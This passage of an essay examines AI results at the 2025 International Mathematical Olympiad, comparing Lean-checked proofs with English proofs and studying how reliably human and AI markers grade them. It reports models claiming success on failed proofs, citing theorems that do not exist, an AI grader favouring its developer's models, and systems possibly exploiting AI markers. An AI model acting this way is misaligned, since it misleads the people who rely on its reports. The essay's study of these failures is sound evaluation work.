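The students' totals include part marks, so taking them away only from the machine would put it at a disadvantage. But an all-or-nothing rule for everyone would penalize students heavily for small slips. A student who solves five problems with a small slip in each might score 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 0. The total is 30, the same as Seed-Prover's, but it would fall to zero under this rule. A Lean prover is much less likely to lose points this way, because Lean reports each slip and the system can correct it before submitting, while students have no such help in the exam room.

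The rule would change most totals only slightly if the IMO resembles the American contest, where, according to Chen, a contestant's total is close to seven times the number of complete solutions, plus or minus some "pocket change". However, even a small change can matter at a medal boundary. ByteDance's list of separate marks is more useful than either total because readers can apply whichever rule they think is fair.

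### An easy problem that was hard in Lean

Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest on their papers, yet Seed-Prover solved Problem 3 by the deadline and not Problem 1. In December 2025, its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, also had trouble with Problem 1, which took it 16.5 hours, compared with 1 hour for Problem 5, 5 hours for Problem 3 and 8 hours for Problem 4. These are elapsed times with many chips working in parallel. The computing budget for each problem was comparable to running one H20 chip for 20 days.

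ByteDance Seed's announcement, *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), counts this as 35 points and describes Lean code for all five problems. But the technical paper credits Problem 2 to Seed-Geometry, and Joseph Myers, in the thread Zheng opened, took this to mean that Problem 2 had no Lean solution. He also noted that three of the five times are longer than the 4.5 hours students get for a whole paper. Under the Grand Challenge's time limit and its requirement for Lean proofs, only Problem 5 would have counted, for 7 points.

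The new result is also weaker evidence than the July run in one respect, because by December people had been discussing the solutions in public for five months and ByteDance's own Lean proof of Problem 1 was online. The paper does, however, rule out any leak of the 2025 problems into the system's training.

The hard part of Problem 1 has a short proof on paper. If n is greater than 3, the triangle has 3n − 3 points along its edges. A line that doesn't run along an edge passes through at most two of them, so n such lines would cover at most 2n, which is fewer than 3n − 3. At least one line must therefore run along an edge, and a line along an edge is never sunny. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3.

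Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, finishes the argument with two cases. If one of the three lines runs along an edge, the other two must cover the remaining three points. One of them must pass through two of these points, so it isn't sunny, and at most one line is sunny. If no line runs along an edge, each line must cover exactly two of the six points. The only way to do this is to join each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, which makes all three lines sunny. Exactly two sunny lines are therefore impossible.

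ByteDance estimates that a line of ordinary mathematics usually becomes 4 to 10 lines of Lean. At that rate, 4,000 lines of Lean would correspond to at least 400 lines of ordinary mathematics, far more than this argument takes.

People who tried to write the proof in Lean by hand also struggled. In the thread *IMO 2025 P1* (von Raumer, 2025), Bolton Bailey called it "a bit of a slog". After about a week he had written 400 lines and still had most of the awkward special cases left. Jakob von Raumer found that even ruling out two sunny lines for n = 3 was "not that easy", though a commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* thought that drawing the diagrams and saying "behold!" was pretty much enough for the same step.

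Part of the trouble was that Mathlib's geometry is abstract, while this problem is about points with particular coordinates. Von Raumer couldn't find a lemma for testing whether a point lies on the line through two others, so he had to write one himself. ByteDance's translators described lines as graphs of functions and treated vertical lines separately, which von Raumer thought might be the best choice. This apparently made things easier, but the proof still took 4,000 lines.

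Myers wondered whether such problems are hard in Lean for everyone or especially hard for AI. The human attempts suggest that some of the difficulty comes from Lean itself, although Yizheng Zhu had submitted a solution by 1 August, which Myers and Zhu list as complete in *Imo2025P1*. The AI systems also seem weaker at combinatorics. On 155 problems from past olympiads, Seed-Prover solved 72 of 85 in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. The combinatorics sample is small, but the new version also solved only 48% of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, some of which have faulty Lean statements. Zheng Yuan, one of the developers, blamed gaps in Mathlib and a shortage of good training problems, which are easy to mistranslate.

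Human difficulty was a poor predictor of Seed-Prover's performance. It solved 47 of 55 problems from the easy positions on past papers and 47 of 56 from the middle ones, almost the same rate, though it did worse on the hardest. In another test set, some of the most difficult problems for Seed-Prover came from an American school contest. These are fairly simple on paper but require counting the roots of a polynomial or relating the roots to its coefficients, which is awkward in Lean.

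Seed-Prover could not solve Problem 6 of 2025. What may be the first complete Lean proof of the problem appeared in February 2026. lean-tom (2026) put its length at about 4,700 lines in *Formalization of IMO 2025 P6 (the Matilda problem)*, not much longer than Seed-Prover's proof of Problem 1.

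## Gold-medal scores for proofs in English in 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported scoring 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 olympiad with proofs written in English. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode for hard problems in its general-purpose language model. OpenAI used an experimental language model that it had not named or released. Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6.

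In 2024, Lean checked proofs worth 21 of Google DeepMind's 28 points. In 2025, no proof checker verified either company's proofs, so all 35 points depended on human graders. The gold cutoff that year was exactly 35, so losing one point would have reduced either result to silver.

### Two sets of markers

IMO coordinators marked Gemini's proofs by the criteria they used for students, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The announcement includes a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming that Gemini scored 35 points.

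OpenAI arranged its own marking. In an announcement reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Alexander Wei, the researcher behind the project, said that three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and that a score became final only when all three agreed. Wei added in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that OpenAI had hired the markers from outside the company.

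These markers almost certainly worked without the official mark schemes, which are confidential. Joseph Myers, who was at the olympiad, didn't think any of the 91 coordinators had assessed OpenAI's proofs. Jackson (2025), in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, reported that Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's technical work, objected that OpenAI had not followed the IMO's marking guidelines and so could not substantiate its claim to gold. Luong worked for a competitor, but he was right that nobody outside the IMO could apply its guidelines.

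A mark scheme matters mainly when a proof contains a slip, since a complete and correct proof earns seven points in any case. Problem 3 is a good example. It concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for all a and b. Contestants have to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. The answer is 4, and a full solution has to include a function that reaches this limit, such as the one with f(4) = 16, f(n) = 1 for odd n, and f(n) = 2 for every other even n.

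Suppose a student gives a function that works except that f(2) = 8. With a = b = 2, the condition requires 8 to divide 2² − 8⁸. But 8 divides 8⁸ and not 2², so the example is invalid. vEnhance (2025), a coordinator for this problem, recalled in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that some students made this mistake and that the mark scheme should have prepared for it better. The scheme was also harsh, and several times vEnhance had to call over the Problem Captain to assure a team leader that it really was that strict.

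A former medallist could spot the same slip but would have to guess how many points to deduct for it. OpenAI's procedure could therefore show that three qualified readers found nothing to deduct, which is good evidence that the proofs were correct, but not that the coordinators would have awarded every point. OpenAI planned to publish its marking criteria along with the proofs, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Readers could then see what standard the markers had applied, but they still couldn't tell whether the IMO used the same one.

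OpenAI also chose and employed the people who judged its work. Requiring them to agree was a useful safeguard. If three markers each had a one-in-five chance of missing a particular gap in a proof, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it only once in 125 times. Agreement protects much less against a gap that most readers would miss for the same reason, such as a false claim that looks like a familiar theorem.

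Neither company's announcement mentions blinding the markers to the fact that a machine had written the proofs. The coordinators could probably have told anyway, since students write their scripts by hand. A blind test would need typed copies of student solutions, some of them flawed, mixed in with the machine's. Without one, it is hard to know whether markers were stricter or more generous with a machine. Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it checks a proof without any information about who wrote it.

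### How official was the official marking?

The day after Google DeepMind's announcement, a volunteer IMO grader wrote in the post *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims that AI solutions had been "officially graded" were "misrepresentations at best". The post didn't name a company. The grader distinguished between consulting a couple of individual coordinators and having proofs marked through channels that the leaders of the problem-setting and coordination had all endorsed.

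*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Such marks are given without the mark schemes and discussions that keep students' scores consistent.

The rush to publish seems to have been partly to blame. OpenAI announced its score at about 6 p.m. Australian time on 19 July, after the award ceremony. *IMO 2025* complained that one company had published within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and cited requests from another company's employees at that evening's dinner as an example of the effect. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over. Myers reported that coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week.

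These complaints don't overturn Google DeepMind's score, since Dolinar confirmed it and named the company, but they leave some doubt about how closely the marking resembled the marking of a student's work. Luong and Lockhart don't say how many coordinators read each proof or whether a Problem Captain reviewed the marks. The difference may have been small for complete solutions, because a leader and a coordinator would have had little to argue about.

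In the closing statement quoted in Jiang's thread, Dolinar also said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" of the AI companies, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped, and that it could not say whether the results were reproducible. He confirmed only that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produces it. Google DeepMind acknowledged the same limits in a note at the end of its announcement, which said that the IMO had confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct but had not reviewed the system or the company's processes.

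Lean would not have removed this limitation, because its kernel can't detect human help any more than a coordinator can. When Harmonic published its Lean proofs that month, readers had to ask the company where the answers had come from. To rule out such help, an independent person would have had to supervise the run. *IMO 2025* recommended that an outside arbiter set and publish the conditions for such tests.

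The lack of rules also affected which results the public heard about. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, no formal agreement governed the AI companies' participation, and the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero. The companies tested their models privately and could withhold a bad score, which Kevin Buzzard had worried about before the contest. If ten companies had tried and only the successful ones had announced their scores, each score could still be accurate, but together they would make AI systems look more reliable than they were.

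### Many attempts, one submission

The protocol that Myers proposed before the contest called for coordinators to mark the proofs and for the system itself to choose which attempt to submit. The table compares the two entries with this protocol and lists some other conditions that affect the score.

| Condition | Gemini Deep Think | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI |
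| Marked by the official criteria | Yes | No |
| Who chose the attempt to submit | Not stated | Not stated |
| Markers unaware of the source | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time limit | 4.5 hours per paper | 4.5 hours per paper |
| Computing power used | Not stated | Not stated |

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* describes a common strategy called best-of-n, in which a model writes many solutions, grades them itself and submits the strongest. The article compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution. Myers's protocol allows it because the machine chooses which solution to submit. If a mathematician on the staff chooses instead, the score partly measures that person's ability to recognise a correct proof.

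Google DeepMind's description suggests that Gemini made the choice. Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before giving a final answer. Brown said in the Sequoia Capital interview that OpenAI had also run several cooperating agents in parallel, but he would not describe the exact techniques. Wei watched the model's partial progress during the run and checked its proofs by hand. He said he had read them out of curiosity and that they were going to the markers anyway. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that he wasn't selecting among them.

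Working in parallel also changes the meaning of the time limit. Each student works alone, but 1,000 copies of a model running for 4.5 hours do 4,500 hours of work between them, equivalent to more than six months without a break. Neither company gave a figure for its own run. In the thread opened by Asher (2025), *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, David Michael Roberts wondered how much energy the solutions had required, since the nine-hour limit, which the students also had, does not restrict electricity use.

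The instructions given to a model can also affect the result. Google DeepMind gave Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions to maths problems and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. This seems closer to what a coach tells a student before the exam than to help with a particular question, but the company didn't include the text in its announcement. A commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* mentioned a separate experiment in which researchers used the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro and added "Let's proceed by induction" to Problem 1. That is a large hint, because induction reduces the problem to a triangle with six points. A marker who saw only the finished proof couldn't tell that someone had suggested induction.

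A system that works in English also has to recognise its own failures. AlphaProof could leave this to Lean, which rejected every incomplete proof. OpenAI's model had no such checker, and on Problem 6 it used a lot of computing power before returning "no answer". Only 6 of the 630 contestants had solved that problem, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a post named after Google DeepMind's announcement.

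Brown contrasted this answer with those of earlier models. Mathematicians had complained to him that when those models couldn't answer a question, they gave a convincing argument containing an error, such as a reversed inequality, that took careful reading to find. Jason Rute had said in Jiang's thread that an AI system working in English must either be right so often that its proofs are worth reading or filter out the wrong ones itself. One refusal is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the model would submit a wrong proof.

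### Reading the proofs

Dolinar reported that IMO graders found Gemini's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Wei called the style of OpenAI's solutions "a little atrocious" and said his small team had not put much effort into making the output readable.

Readers on the Lean forum disagreed about how much this mattered. One, whose account no longer exists, couldn't understand the proofs and concluded that the score "depends on how charitable the grader is". Andy Jiang liked the style, which reminded him of someone explaining a proof aloud and leaving out unnecessary grammar. The proofs seemed clear to him, but he said he had only skimmed some of them and hadn't checked the mathematics.

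IMO coordinators are used to awkward scripts. For Problem 3, vEnhance read solutions in Bulgarian, Mongolian, Persian and several other languages, and often had more trouble with the handwriting than with the language. The exact claim mattered, because a result for some prime is different from one for all sufficiently large primes or for all odd primes. A terse style is risky if it drops the word that distinguishes them, because the marker then has to decide which result the writer meant, and a charitable reading affects the mathematics as well as the presentation.

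Alex Meiburg had seen people say they would take points off a student who wrote like OpenAI's model, but he preferred its style to that of models that write "by a standard result" to cover an invalid step. When a textbook author skips details, he trusts that the author could supply them, but he doesn't trust a language model in the same way. He feared a period in which readers would have to choose between elegant proofs that might mislead them and explicit ones that were tiresome to read.

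The markers' comments on Gemini's clarity are therefore useful but limited evidence. A clear proof is easier to check, so a verdict on it is more likely to be right. But a system that has learned what clear proofs look like can write a false one in the same style. Brown gave an example of how easily tone can take the place of content. He said the proofs were "beyond my ability to comprehend", but he could gauge the model's confidence as it worked, because it often wrote "good" when its confidence was high and used many question marks when it was low, though he knew this didn't tell him whether the model was right.

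OpenAI considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs to make them more readable, but published the originals for transparency. This was better for anyone who wanted to check the score, because the markers had graded only the original text. Brown thought the rewritten proofs would still be correct, but a rewrite can repair a gap or introduce one. AlphaProof's Lean proofs from the year before were at least as hard to read, but this didn't affect whether the kernel accepted them.

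### Checks after publication

Both companies published their proofs online, so other people could mark them again. A commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* read both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and believed that each contained a valid proof and would most likely earn seven points. OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 had long, repetitive stretches.

OpenAI's model solved Problem 1 the way the commenter had and expected most people to, while Gemini proved a more general lemma that also rules out the awkward case of exactly two sunny lines. The commenter found Gemini's approach less intuitive but neater, and was slightly suspicious that its training had included an equivalent problem. Reading the proof more closely would not show whether it had, and Dolinar had said the IMO could not answer such questions about methods.

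This was an informal check by one person, who hadn't gone through the answers to Problem 3 and found the geometry in Problem 2 unpleasant to read. It still gives OpenAI's case some support, because the commenter was not working for the company. Public proofs also let competitors look for mistakes, and Luong reportedly objected to the marking procedure, not to any step in the proofs.

A Lean version would be a stricter test. In Asher's thread, the developer GasStationManager asked how difficult it would be for a model to translate one of OpenAI's solutions into Lean, but nobody there produced a translation. Harmonic and ByteDance both published Lean proofs for Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5. These confirm the answers but not the arguments in the English proofs, since a solution can reach the right answer and still have a gap.

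Even a direct translation that Lean accepted would show only that the English proof could be completed, not that it was already complete. If the English proof skips a step, the translator may fill it in without noticing, or one of Lean's tactics may prove it automatically. Lean would then accept the translation, although a coordinator might have deducted a point from the original.

### Why both companies left Lean

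Google DeepMind had practical reasons to switch from Lean to English. Unlike AlphaProof, Gemini worked from the official problem descriptions without translation into Lean, and it finished within the 4.5-hour limit instead of taking days. According to Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*, the notes to a podcast interview with Google DeepMind's Yi Tay, professors in Australia typed in the problems as they came out. Working in English also fitted the students' rules better because, as Willison pointed out, Lean would have counted as a tool.

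The rise from 28 points to 35 doesn't reliably measure what the company gained by switching. The two exams had different problems, and vEnhance thought the first five in 2025 were "surprisingly accessible". Problem 3 was much easier than the Jury had expected, and 45 contestants scored exactly 35 points. Problem 6 was extremely hard. Because the gap in difficulty between the first five problems and the last was so large, systems of quite different ability could have ended up with the same score.

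Both companies also wanted methods that would work outside mathematics. The Latent Space notes summarise the argument at Google DeepMind for setting AlphaProof aside as "If one model can't do it, can we get to AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can handle most intellectual tasks. On this view, a specialised prover might score higher at the olympiad and still be the wrong thing to build. The notes describe the decision as bold and not widely shared. Luong and Lockhart wrote that Google DeepMind was still working on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and that they expected future systems to combine both kinds of reasoning.

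OpenAI had declined the IMO's offer of a Lean contest because it was focusing on general reasoning in natural language. Brown added that nobody had approached the company about a natural-language version. This helps explain why OpenAI's proofs had no official marks, but it is only a partial excuse, because Myers had written in June that developers who wanted independent marking should already have been talking to the organisers. Google DeepMind did get coordinators to mark its proofs.

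OpenAI was attracted to English proofs partly because they are hard to check. Brown compared the IMO with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 that a computer can mark instantly. An IMO proof is several pages long and can take experts hours to grade. Wei said that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than formalisation does. A training method that depends on Lean can't improve a model's legal arguments or business plans, because no kernel can check them, but a method that works on English proofs might.

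Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked whether the result meant that informal verification could now match or surpass formal verification. Brown said this was not the right conclusion, and Wei called the two approaches "orthogonal". Brown expected general systems to use Lean the way mathematicians do, as a specialised tool that is valuable for some jobs.

Without Lean, the companies needed another way to tell good proofs from bad ones during training, and neither explains its method in these accounts. Google DeepMind thanks 50 experts for "data and evaluations" in its announcement, which suggests that people did much of the judging. The Latent Space notes mention language models as judges and majority votes among a model's own answers as ways to improve its reasoning. A participant in Asher's thread noticed that members of the AlphaProof team were still in the acknowledgements and guessed that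 Google DeepMind had used Lean to train a model that checks proofs in English.

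## The same problems marked by people and checked by Lean

Each of the 2025 gold-medal scores came from a few markers reading five complete proofs, which is too small a sample to show how often markers make mistakes. Researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute of Sofia University, collected better evidence by having experts mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, some of them twice. Google has also published 60 olympiad problems in both English and Lean. AI models scored much higher on the English versions, but the two sets of scores are harder to compare than they seem.

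### MathArena's two olympiads

MathArena, a project by researchers at ETH and INSAIT, tests AI models on new competitions soon after they're held. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model attempted every problem four times, producing 264 solutions. All four markers had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Each took three problems, so two people marked every solution independently. The USAMO doesn't publish its mark schemes, so the markers wrote their own, and they practised on three problems from the year before.

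At first, the markers received solutions without the models' names. Solutions from five models added after the initial marking were not fully anonymous, and these five included all four models that scored above 5%.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure for the 2025 IMO, again with two independent markers and anonymous solutions. This time each model wrote 32 proofs for each problem, judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. The table gives the leading models' average scores out of 42.

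| Model | USAMO 2025, single attempts | IMO 2025, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 2.9 |

GPT-5 scored 16 points, three short of a bronze medal, on the same problems on which Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's experimental systems each scored 35. One marker who looked through some of the unfiltered attempts estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament. The marker also noticed that some of the losing proofs seemed more coherent than the winning ones but contained more factual errors.

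On the USAMO problems, the markers recorded the first serious error in each failed solution. The most common kind was faulty logic, including unjustified steps. The models also assumed things they hadn't proved, generalized from a few small cases, or kept trying the same hopeless approach. o3-mini often called a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models claimed success in every attempt except two by o3 at Problem 2.

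When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't find a proof, it often cited a plausible theorem that doesn't seem to exist, which is particularly awkward for a marker. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the researchers could not find. Balunovic and colleagues saw less of this at the IMO, but it still occurred.

### How often experts make mistakes

MathArena reports the average of the two markers' scores, which hides how often they disagreed. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in a larger project. Over four weeks, 13 markers with similar backgrounds judged 5,062 proofs by six models. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, with a short justification and no partial credit, but could decline to judge a proof they found too convoluted. About a tenth of the proofs had two markers each, and the two agreed on 90.4% of these.

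The agreement rate gives a rough estimate of the markers' error rate. If each marker is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because experts tend to miss the same gaps, and two markers who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

Most of the disagreements arose because one marker had overlooked an error and passed a flawed proof. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus were incorrect. If markers made no other kind of mistake, each would have to pass about 9% of the incorrect proofs to produce the observed disagreement, and about one in nine of the proofs that a marker accepted would be wrong.

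Experts sometimes reject correct proofs too. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, several people marked the same solutions to 18 questions. Pairs of markers agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some second markers failed a solution because they didn't know that a theorem it cited was real. The researchers expected fewer such mistakes from the main markers, who knew their own questions better. But any marker who doesn't recognize a theorem has to look it up to find out whether it is real or Gemini invented it.

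These studies measure agreement between experts, not how many known errors the experts catch. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers plant errors in AI-written proofs and count how many expert markers miss, or give experts polished and rough versions of the same argument to see whether style changes their verdict. The USAMO marks offer slight evidence about the effect of style. Petrov and colleagues praised o3-mini and o1-pro for presenting their solutions clearly and logically, yet the two models scored only 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42. Clear presentation did not earn very bad proofs high marks, but it might still help a proof with one subtle gap.

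Petrov and colleagues found more evidence that AI markers are easily misled. They gave o3-mini the mark schemes and a correct solution to each problem and asked it to mark the USAMO scripts. It awarded 23.8 points to the model QwQ, which had earned 1.2 from the human markers. The researchers thought this was probably because QwQ often wrote simple solutions that were easy to follow. o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts', but it favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer. On average it added about 8.5 points to the totals of OpenAI's models and 2.8 to those of the others.

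AI markers have improved quickly but still make characteristic mistakes. On a test set from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, almost as often as two experts agreed with each other. However, the marker in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) sometimes treated a false claim at the centre of a proof as a missing justification and gave partial credit for an invalid argument. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a system called TROJAN that generates large numbers of adversarial proofs. Their study is about AI markers, but a similar collection would be useful for testing human markers.

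Markers sometimes disagree about what a proof must justify, even when neither has overlooked an error. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared a human marker's verdicts on 1,000 solutions with those of three AI judges, counting a proof as correct only if all three accepted it. The verdicts differed on 121 solutions. Another model re-examined 40 of these and agreed with the AI judges on 18, which doesn't prove that the human marker was wrong in those cases. The model's explanations often depended on a question such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Two people can understand a proof perfectly and still disagree about that. In Lean the question doesn't arise, because the system has to find the theorem in Mathlib or prove it.

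### Sixty problems in English and in Lean

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the English version of Google's 60 problems as IMO-ProofBench. The 30 Basic problems go up to the level of an IMO Problem 2 or 5. The 30 Advanced problems form five complete olympiads. IMO medallists wrote 18 of these problems for the benchmark, six are altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, and the other six are from the 2025 USAMO.

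Experts mark each solution from zero to seven. The guideline is seven points for a complete proof, six for one with minor errors, one for some relevant progress and zero for anything else, but markers may give any whole number in that range. The version of Gemini Deep Think that won gold in 2025 earned 89.0% of the points on the Basic set and 65.7% on the Advanced set.

Experts marked solutions to the USAMO problems for both Google and MathArena. Out of 42 points, o3 averaged 9.1 in MathArena's study and received 22 in Google's. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 10.3 in MathArena's and 14 in Google's, and o4-mini received 8.0 and 10. The two groups of experts did not read the same solutions, and Google's figures appear to come from one run of each model, so much of the difference may be due to chance or to how the researchers ran the models. Still, the difference of about 13 points for o3 is a good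 reason not to read much into small gaps between different studies' scores for proofs written in English.

Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) published the Lean version, Lean-IMO-Bench, in *LEAP*. Lean experts wrote and checked all 60 formal statements by hand, which reduces the risk of errors like those in the statements of older test sets. The table shows the baseline results.

| Task | Model | Measure | Basic | Advanced |
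|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof in English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of points, one attempt | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Write a proof in Lean | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Problems solved at least once in 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Write a proof in Lean | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average success rate per attempt | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Translate a given English proof into Lean | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Problems solved at least once in 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
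| Translate a given English proof into Lean | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average success rate per attempt | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The scores of 55.2% and 20.0% come from different models. The English scores belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, and Kung and colleagues took them from the earlier study, so the table doesn't show how any single model performs in both languages.

The scores also measure different things. The English percentages include partial credit, so a model that earned one point on every problem would score 14% without completing a single proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 17.6% on the Advanced set is 37 points out of 210, enough for at most five complete solutions. Its 116 points on the Basic set are enough for at most 16. In Lean, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed one Advanced problem and six Basic ones, so the gap in complete solutions on the Advanced set is at most four.

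On the other hand, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 128 attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed. This rule is reasonable in Lean, which identifies a successful attempt automatically, whereas a person or a model has to find the correct proof among attempts written in English. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs of each problem for the Open Proof Corpus, choosing one by comparing them in pairs raised its success rate from 26% to 47%, but this method still sometimes chose a wrong proof when a correct one was available. With only one attempt at each problem in Lean, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have solved between one and two of the 30 Basic problems on average, and usually none of the Advanced ones.

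The closest match for Gemini 3.1 Pro is an expert-marked score for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) quotes a leaderboard that gives Gemini 3 Pro 30.0% on the Advanced set in English, or at most nine complete solutions. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the English problems as part of a larger system, but used human markers only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and an AI marker for the rest. It also warns that a difference between the AI marker's scores and the experts' could mean that the system was exploiting the AI marker.

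Kung and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning is not the bottleneck, because the model can already solve these problems in English. On the Advanced set, an older model's score of 17.6% is weak support for this. The translation task is better evidence. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct English proof, so it no longer had to find the argument, and it still solved only six Basic problems and one Advanced problem. The proof helped somewhat on the Advanced set, where the model's success rates correspond to about 8 successful attempts out of 3,840 without an English proof and about 31 with one, but in each case all the successes were on a single problem.

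### What LEAP adds

LEAP is a framework that lets a general-purpose model build a Lean proof in stages without extra training. The model first writes an informal proof of the theorem, translates it into Lean, and revises the code in response to Lean's error messages. If this fails, it writes a plan that divides the theorem into lemmas, then a Lean outline that leaves their proofs blank, as Seed-Prover 1.5 does. The model then works on each lemma in the same way, dividing it further if necessary.

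The framework records its progress in a graph. A theorem may have several plans and needs only one to succeed, but a plan succeeds only when the model has proved all its lemmas. Plans can share lemmas, so a lemma proved for one plan remains available if the model switches to another.

An AI reviewer also judges whether the lemmas make the problem easier. Kung and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's value with Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam. Without the reviewer, the model replaced the defined terms in a statement with their definitions, then reversed the replacement and proposed the original statement as a new lemma. Lean accepted the outline because a statement follows from itself. The system repeated this step and failed in all eight runs. With the reviewer, it solved the problem within two runs.

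The next table shows how many problems each system solved in each half of Lean-IMO-Bench. Every system except the one in the first row had two runs.

| System | Basic, out of 30 | Advanced, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, 128 attempts | 6 | 1 |
| Aristotle | 23 | 6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 |
| LEAP | 25 | 17 |

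LEAP used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in the first row, and raised its total from 7 problems to 42. The formal statements were the same, and Lean still had to accept every proof. At least 35 of the model's original failures were therefore on problems it could solve with LEAP's method. The low baseline reflected the difficulty of writing a long Lean proof in one go more than the limits of the model's mathematics.

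Some of the improvement was mathematical rather than better translation, because LEAP also gave the model more chances to think of new lemmas and change its approach. A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. On the Basic set, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 problems with one initial attempt and up to 20 rounds of corrections, compared with 6 in 128 separate attempts. Some of the error messages may have exposed mistakes in the mathematics, but many beginners in Lean have the right idea and still need many tries to get it accepted. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, did worse with corrections, solving two problems instead of three.

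The results also depend on the subject. LEAP solved all 30 problems in algebra and number theory, 10 of the 16 in combinatorics, and only 2 of the 14 in geometry. The other systems did almost as badly or worse in geometry, which is hard to express in Lean without special tools. A system that writes its proofs in English doesn't have this disadvantage, because a person marking a geometry proof can follow it with the help of a figure.

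LEAP solved 17 Advanced problems, close to what the 2025 gold-medal version of Deep Think managed in English. Deep Think scored 65.7%, which means it solved at most 19 completely. Newer systems that write proofs in English score higher. The leaderboard quoted in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 76.7%, or at most 23 complete solutions.

### How the two kinds of error change a score

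A false acceptance occurs when a marker passes a wrong proof. A false rejection here occurs when the system has a correct argument but can't write it in a form that Lean accepts. Lean correctly rejects the code, but the result is a misleading measure of whether the system understood the problem.

The next table uses invented numbers. Suppose a system writes 100 solutions in English, 40 with a correct argument and 60 with a serious flaw. An expert marks them all, and the system also tries to turn each one into a Lean proof.

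| Invented example | Correct arguments accepted, out of 40 | Flawed arguments accepted, out of 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect marking | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Expert marker | 40 | 6 | 46% |
| Lean | 12 | 0 | 12% |

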